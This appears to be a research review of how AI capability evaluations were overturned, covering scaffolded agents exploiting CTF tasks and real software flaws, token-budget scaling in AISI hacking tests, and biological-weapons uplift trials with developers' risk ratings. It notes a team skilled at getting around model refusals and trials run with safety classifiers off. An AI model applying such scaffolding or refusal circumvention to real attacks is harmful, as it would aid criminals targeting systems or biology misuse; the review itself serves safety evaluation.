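*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice platform. In the first published results, GPT-4 solved 40. In March 2024, Google DeepMind left out some of the tasks and reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the remaining 81. In September, a more elaborate agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85 (95%) in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, using fairly ordinary methods.

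This series overstates the effect of scaffolding, because the models and the number of tasks also changed. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research dropped 15 tasks, mostly because the tasks needed internet resources that were no longer available. If those 15 counted as failures, the score would be 81%, still above EnIGMA's.

Their paper also makes a fairer comparison by testing one model, GPT-4o, in several set-ups. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with the original InterCode agent and a single attempt, and 43 with ten attempts. It solved 79 within five attempts when it had a wider set of tools, up to 30 turns, prompts to reason before acting and a planning step. Using the newer o1-preview for the planning step added only two more tasks.

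No single improvement accounted for the gain. When improvements were removed one at a time from the best set-up, the agent still solved between 73 and 79 tasks. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, and o1-preview still doing the planning, it solved 71, far more than GPT-4o had solved with the old agent.

The researchers worried that the models had seen some answers in training. To check, they told an agent to submit answers without doing the exercises, and it got nine right. Seven of those were probably just easy, but the researchers could not settle whether the models had seen the answers. Even if all nine came from memory, subtracting them from GPT-4o's 79 would leave 70, far more than 26.

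Palisade never tested Gemini 1.0, so its work did not disprove DeepMind's finding about that model. After December 2024, however, nobody could cite a low score on InterCode-CTF as evidence that current models were bad at hacking without first showing that the agent was as good as Palisade's.

### One agent and a team of agents

A research group at the University of Illinois published three papers in 2024 that show how much a hacking result can depend on the set-up. The earliest, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, gave GPT-4 documents about hacking and a detailed prompt, then tested it on practice websites. When the researchers removed either the documents or the detailed prompt, GPT-4 exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones.

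In April, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) then tested models on 15 flaws in real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. The flaws had been disclosed but not yet patched on the test system. Given the public description of each flaw, a GPT-4 agent written in 91 lines of code exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts, and succeeded on 40% of individual attempts. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none.

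Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate over five attempts fell to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. Fang and colleagues called it fortunate that their agent needed the description, since attackers would be limited to flaws that defenders could already know about. The agent identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of them. The researchers suspected that a separate planner and helper agents would do better.

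*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, first released in June 2024) divided the work of exploiting website flaws among several copies of GPT-4. One explored the website and planned, a second chose which specialist to use, and six specialists each handled particular kinds of attack. In the March 2025 revision, these agents together exploited 42% of 14 web flaws within five attempts without being given any description of the flaws, and succeeded on 18% of individual attempts. A single GPT-4 agent on the same flaws did half as well over five attempts and about a quarter as well on one.

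The 42% is not directly comparable with the 7% from April, because the flaws were different. The comparison within the later paper is sound, and it implies that the single agent succeeded on about 21% of the newer set. That set has only 14 flaws, and 42% is six of them, so the size of the improvement is rather uncertain.

Fang and colleagues said in April that *their agent* needed the description, and that remained true. But within about two months, this result overturned the broader reading that GPT-4 could not exploit unknown flaws.

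### Why scaffolding helps

Tools make up for particular weaknesses in language models. For example, the models are unreliable at exact arithmetic, and the tests in *CyberSecEval 2* often required precise lengths and conversions between number formats, which a Python tool computes correctly. Feedback from the program also helps, because a model can use the result of its last input to correct an attempt that nearly worked.

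Extra attempts help only to the extent that they differ from one another. On Meta's buffer overflow tests, 20 attempts with the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20 but Gemini 1.5 Pro's only from 0.01 to 0.02, because Gemini's answers varied much less.

Having a planner hand each idea to a fresh agent avoids two other problems. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long hacking session soon fills that space with web pages and error messages. Zhu and colleagues also note that a single agent that has started on one type of attack has difficulty going back to try another. When they kept the specialist agents but chose among them at random, success on individual attempts fell by a factor of 13.

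Sometimes a clearer instruction is the only scaffolding change needed. Naptime's prompt, like Meta's, did not mention that solving the buffer overflow tests required exploiting a flaw. Adding one sentence to explain this raised the score of the small Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

Better scaffolding helps only models that are good enough to use it. Over 20 attempts, Naptime's tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests only from 0.19 to 0.21. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, exploited no vulnerabilities in the multi-agent set-up that worked with GPT-4, partly because they refused or kept repeating the same mistake. A claim that a weak model cannot do a task is therefore fairly safe from better scaffolding, but the risk that scaffolding will overturn such a claim grows as models improve.

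### Measuring the gain in training compute

A rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on one test is hard to compare with a rise from 26 to 79 tasks on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is *C′/C*, where *C* is the amount of computation used to train a model that reaches a certain score with the help of a tool or scaffold, and *C′* is the amount that would be needed to train a similar model to reach the same score without help.

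The calculation for Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, shows how this works. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, Toolformer beat GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 21 times as many. Because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than just matching it, the gain on these benchmarks was more than 20. On translation, the tools brought no significant improvement, which is a gain of 1.

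Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. One of them, a scaffold called LATS, explores several possible solutions to a programming problem and learns from the failures. With it, GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4, which took an estimated ten times as much computation to train. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem, but the cost was still trivial compared with that of training GPT-4, which the paper put at around $50 million for computation alone. A criminal group that could not afford to train GPT-4 could therefore still afford to run LATS.

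Davidson and colleagues relied on results published by others and had little confidence in any individual estimate. They also did not know how gains from combined techniques add up. Their measure fails in the case that matters most for incapability claims, where the model cannot do the task at all without the scaffold. To allow for future improvements, they suggested a safety buffer, much like the cautious thresholds of Goemans and colleagues.

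### Larger budgets in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, evaluators routinely gave models tools and room to reason. The more important choice became how much computation to allow, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that the institute and the security firm Irregular had run with unusually large token budgets. Earlier models tended to get stuck, so extra tokens were mostly wasted. Models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

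On these tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in simulated attacks on company and industrial networks, and another AISI study found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the best models' time horizons on hacking tasks, at a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. The horizon was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the tasks that would show a longer horizon. For example, one simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

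Hacking seems to benefit more from extra inference compute than most kinds of work do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger budgets than usual on five other tests and let them resubmit answers.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
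| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are averages, and they differed widely between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual budgets on the two software tests were already generous, which explains part of the contrast, but this doesn't explain the HealthBench result, because its usual budget was tiny. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

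How the model uses the tokens matters too. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 9 points without feedback on whether earlier answers were right, and 25 points with it. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test on flaws in real software, a second attempt that started with a cleared memory and a few lessons from the failed first attempt added 5 to 7 points.

### When more effort does not help

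Some evaluators have tried other scaffolds without getting better results. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using its own scaffold. It then tried Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming work, which gave less than an hour. A simple scaffold that summarises old material to free up space also did worse than METR's. METR could not run all three on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

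METR had also allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It concluded that a different scaffold was unlikely to change its finding of low risk over the following six months. AISI cited METR's results as a sign that its own gains in hacking might not hold for all software tasks.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software tests by about 25%, while McFadyen and colleagues found almost no further improvement with larger budgets. Most of the benefit on software tasks of this kind therefore seems to come within the first several million tokens, about where METR saw the gains tail off.

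Extra tokens do not always help, even in hacking. In a testing exercise that *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reported in January, one unnamed model gained almost nothing on the hacking test Cybench from a substantially larger token budget, apparently because it used the additional tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found in July that success on Cybench does rise with spending, but very unevenly across models. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which studied agents that train other models, offers a possible explanation. On its hardest test, roughly 14 million extra tokens led to only one more solved problem. When the task needed a strategy that the agent had not started with, the agent used the extra tokens only to refine the wrong strategy.

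The METR comparison is weaker evidence against the importance of scaffolding than it appears. For the same model, METR's scaffold gave a horizon nearly three times as long as OpenAI's. An evaluator who relied on OpenAI's scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model's capability. METR avoided this mistake because it had spent a long time improving its own scaffold, and it noted that the simple alternative had received far less work.

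### Whether the gap is closing

The kind of mistake Meta made in April 2024 is now less likely. Few serious evaluators would now ask a model to exploit a flaw without giving it tools or room to reason. METR's failure to improve on its own scaffold also suggests that careful evaluators already get most of the easy gains from scaffolding.

Evaluations that limit computation understate models' hacking ability by a growing margin. When AISI estimated horizons with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the trend across models from the past year was about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the additional tokens. An evaluator who keeps the same token budget from year to year will underestimate that ability by more each time. This effect is less evident in ordinary software work, where extra tokens soon stop helping.

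Attackers can afford these budgets. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An evaluator pays much more in total, since a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several runs of each.

A developer who tests a model's hacking ability with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could therefore understate its horizon by a factor of about seven. If a dangerous task required a horizon eight times longer than the measured one, an attacker could close nearly all of that gap by giving the same model more tokens.

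## 2024 to 2026: claims that models gave no real help with biological weapons

Anyone with a better scaffold can test the claim that a model cannot hack, but researchers cannot responsibly test a claim about biological weapons by having someone make a weapon. They instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a safer, related task with a model than without it. No public experiment has shown a model giving a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. Even so, in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped claiming that their best models could not give that much help.

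The early reassurance came from two studies in January 2024, which compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. An earlier classroom exercise had found that chatbots gave out relevant information, but it produced no controlled estimate of uplift, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

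### RAND's planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the research organisation RAND asked teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. There were 12 main teams and four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two unnamed AI models. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

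Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main score was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, so that good logistics could not make up for bad biology. One plan got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a main score of 2.37.

Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier" of language models.

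The 12 published scores don't support so firm a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from about 1.25 points worse to 0.8 points better. For the result to be statistically significant, the models would have had to raise the average score by about a full point, so the exercise would probably have missed an improvement of half a point.

Differences between the teams mattered more than access to a model. The best of all 15 plans scored 5.24 and came from an extra team skilled at getting around models' refusals. That team owed its score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, and it skipped a formal review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. No similar team worked without a model, so these scores cannot show whether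 the models helped beginners.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The result therefore partly reflects safeguards, but an argument that a model is unable to help has to hold without them. Mouton and colleagues' claim was also about models from summer 2023, and they stated that they had not measured how far those models were from being able to help.

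### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, described a larger trial. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists in that half had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one.

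In sessions of up to five hours, participants worked on five tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Outside experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than those without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not make participants faster or their answers more original.

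None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift". A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter, particularly in a small study. With 25 people in each group, a simple one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

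OpenAI also made many comparisons, so it required stronger evidence for each one. With 20 comparisons, for example, the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 would fall to 0.0025, and an effect would have to be about one standard deviation to have the same 80% chance of detection. This correction makes false alarms less likely but also misses more real effects. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

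OpenAI acknowledged this problem. It wrote that missing a real danger could do far more harm than raising a false alarm, and that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It tried using a score of 8 out of 10 as the threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

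The trial may have understated what GPT-4 could do, because participants used it without browsing or data-analysis tools. It also tested only whether people could find and write down information, not whether they could do the laboratory work.

No published rerun has shown that GPT-4 gives large uplift, so nobody has overturned OpenAI's claim. RAND's claim was about language models in general, so later models could make it false.

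### How the developers' ratings changed

OpenAI's safety framework at the time had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for biological threats. In September, it rated o1-preview medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI still held that the model could not enable non-experts to reproduce one, because they would lack the necessary laboratory skills. In December, it also rated the full o1 medium.

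In February 2025, OpenAI released the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI still gave it a medium rating, but wrote that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It repeated the warning for o3 in April. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that OpenAI expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the high level (Fortune, 2025). On 17 July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

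Anthropic had moved slightly earlier. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary safeguards, but warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger ones. Its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, followed in May. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) stated that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, so Anthropic released that model under the stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. It judged that Sonnet 4 was still below the threshold for them.

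The tests behind the May decision included a controlled trial that measured how much the models helped people work out how to acquire a biological weapon. Compared with participants who had no model, those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high and those with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

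| Date | Model | Developer's position on biology | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low risk | Not shown to be false |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Could help experts plan, could not enable non-experts | Not shown to be false |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below the threshold, though the next model might not be | Not shown to be false |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium, but on the cusp of helping novices | Not shown to be false |
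| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out dangerous uplift | Anthropic withdrew the claim for its best model |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High capability, as a precaution | OpenAI withdrew the claim for its best model |

The statements about the four earlier models still stand. But in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each withdrew a broader assurance that even its best model could not give a novice serious help, although neither had proof that the assurance was false. Anthropic did so about three months after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI less than five months after publishing the deep research card.

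### A test on which models beat the experts

The best-known test result from this period came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments, intended to test know-how that virologists normally pick up in the laboratory and that is hard to find online. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, with internet access, while o3 scored 43.8%. Compared with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, o3 did better than 94% of them, as METR (2026) also notes.

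Developers had often relied on the idea that models knew textbook biology but could not replace experience. After this result, they could no longer cite low scores on written troubleshooting questions as evidence for it.

The result is much weaker evidence of what a novice could do with o3. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and each question already describes the problem to solve. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, or may not notice that the model's answer is wrong.

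### Stein-Perlman's criticism

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' reports mostly did not support their claims of safety. He mainly objected that they published test results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe. The models often seemed to do well on the tests of dangerous abilities, which made an explanation more necessary.

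OpenAI's report on o3, one of his examples, gave results from four biology tests. o3 did well enough on one that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", and it matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not reached the high level, but didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores or what scores would have changed its mind.

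Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The scores it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

Stein-Perlman also objected to Anthropic's repeated point that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, since a less capable model can still be dangerous. He called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd, including the one for the uplift trial. He also noticed that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had said that LAB-Bench, the test of laboratory knowledge, was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. With Claude 4, Anthropic reported that its models were below the threshold on the test and did not mention the earlier warning.

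The developers' position, as far as they have stated one, rests on precaution. In its 2025 account of how it was preparing for more capable models, OpenAI wrote that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards. This was a general policy statement, not a reply to Stein-Perlman, but it addresses part of his criticism, because a company that assumes its model is dangerous and adds safeguards no longer has to prove that the model is weak.

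When a company clears a model, as with Sonnet 4, it cannot rely on precaution. It is arguing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and it has to explain that argument. Developers could name a result that would change their decision, even if the exact number was somewhat arbitrary because nobody knows how much uplift is dangerous, as OpenAI admitted in a January 2024 study. OpenAI nearly did this in the same study, when it used 8 out of 10 as its level of concern.

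### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

While the companies were withdrawing their claims, researchers were starting to test them in real laboratories. Two early trials were too small to settle anything. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists both. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. The other was a pilot with two groups of five, and its results tended to favour the group with AI. Its participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no previous laboratory experience.

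*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

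Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The people who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
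| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks. The models made no significant difference to it (p = 0.759). Only the difference in the last row of the table is significant (p = 0.025).

The main result is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet-only success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect.

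Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model, though they chose this analysis after seeing the results. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This estimate is more informative than either 2024 study because it gives a rough upper limit. Models from mid-2025 probably did not triple a typical novice's chance of completing a typical task.

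The models also seemed to help people get modestly further. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Getting through more of the steps could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of making predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. On average, they predicted that 12% of the novices would complete the central tasks without models and 27% with them. They overestimated how well the novices would do, and greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

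Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, so the trial is some evidence that Anthropic withdrew a claim that was still true, at least for people like these participants. It is weak evidence about the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it that way. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, which made their task easier than it would be in reality, but they also had only a few hours of training in using the models and no specialised software. Somebody who knew more biology might also have benefited more, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may get more out of a model than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

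### The difference between the screen and the bench

Models of the same generation helped novices far more when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with models beat those experts on three.

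The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Safeguards made little difference, as nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, even when it could also have been used to cause harm.

This finding contradicts the broader claim that many people took from RAND's study, that language models offered nothing useful beyond what was on the internet. It does not test RAND's exact claim, because Zhang's participants were not planning attacks. Anthropic's acquisition trial in May 2025 came closer to testing it, but the trial covered only one part of an attack and, according to the comparison of uplift studies, Anthropic reported the results descriptively. There was therefore evidence against the broader claim by February 2026 at the latest, and arguably by May 2025.

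The usual explanation for the gap between results on the computer and results in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Participants' opinions in the Active Site trial fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over time, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

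*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, points to a different cause. It examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Choosing the pieces required only a computer, so the models should have been useful.

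In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most people failed at the hands-on stage. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%.

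Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that bad advice from the models partly caused the disappointing result. They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been generally more careful, in which case 41% is too optimistic for everyone else.

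Other work from 2026 also makes laboratory inexperience look like a weaker barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialist biology software, which could reduce the expertise people need to use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a finding that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. The Active Site trial is a good reason not to assume that a novice could follow such guidance successfully.

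No published trial has repeated Active Site's experiment with models from 2026. The experiment's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the companies had newer models by 18 February 2026, the date of the paper. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It also recommends running such trials every six months, but even at that pace, each result would describe the previous generation of models.

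### Known weapons and new ones

In 2026 the dispute narrowed to the claim that Anthropic's best models had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for new weapons. On known weapons, Anthropic had said in May 2025 that it could not rule out that Opus 4 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make one. On 1 September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could do so.

That judgment contradicts any claim that current models give such people no real help. Anthropic's conclusion about its own model is meaningful evidence because the company had a commercial reason to conclude the opposite. But it is not a public demonstration, so the older claim is better described as withdrawn than overtaken.

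For new weapons, Anthropic regards rare experts as the limiting factor, and it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not replace them. Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biology tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic released it with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

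This partly answers Stein-Perlman. Anthropic now attributes its verdict to particular weaknesses in the model, which implies that fixing them could change the verdict. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the verdict on Mythos 5.1, asked Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had added its newest automated test for this threshold in May 2026.

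Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also updated the definition of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The update came after the June verdict on Mythos 5 and before the September verdicts on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the claim that Anthropic's models remain below the threshold may not have meant the same thing throughout.

Trained scientists matter more to this claim than novices do, and there is now some evidence of how they use the models. On 10 September, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Research that could support a weapon can also have a legitimate purpose, so these cases do not prove that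 anybody was building one. They also do not show how much Claude helped. The laboratory trials studied novices, so they provide little evidence about trained scientists.

Anthropic's November verdict on Mythos 5.2 followed the same pattern. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI has also begun testing for more advanced abilities. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three tests, which measure whether a model can predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, whether it can invent new computational methods, and how much simulated laboratory work it can do alone.

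Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The company compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than with the internet. This is a sensible way to measure how much one more release adds to the risk. But a finding that Beam gave no more help than Kimi K3 would not show that either model was safe, and it could stay true while both became more dangerous. Reflection stated that the trial was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

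## 2025 to 2026: claims about what models could not hack

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described the model as a rather weak hacker. It could draft phishing emails and explain some security flaws, but it made things up, could read only a limited amount of text at once, and was no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws or moving around a network. The 2024 scaffolding experiments, which used the same model, undermined part of that account.

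By late 2025, OpenAI was making the more modest claim that even its best model could not automate serious attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It stopped affirming this after 79 days. Less than ten months after the original claim, it announced a model that it believed could attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

### Below the High threshold

On 18 November 2025, OpenAI judged that its new programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did not reach the High threshold for hacking. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) defines a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale. It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

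OpenAI had looked at past attacks that caused severe harm in either of these ways. Each had required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI therefore used three tests: professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, attacks on small simulated networks, and CVE-Bench, which measured how consistently the model could find and exploit real flaws in web applications on a single attempt. A model had to do very well on all three before OpenAI would consider it High, so a poor result on any one was enough to support the claim.

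GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than OpenAI's earlier models and completed most of the simulated networks, but OpenAI found it too inconsistent on CVE-Bench. The company argued that even occasional mistakes rule out hacking on a large scale. That argument makes sense for targets with good monitoring, where one clumsy attempt can alert the defenders. It is less convincing for a criminal with thousands of poorly monitored targets, who can tolerate failing on most of them.

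In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. It also concluded that the results did not suggest the model could automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or enable people to find and exploit operationally relevant flaws.

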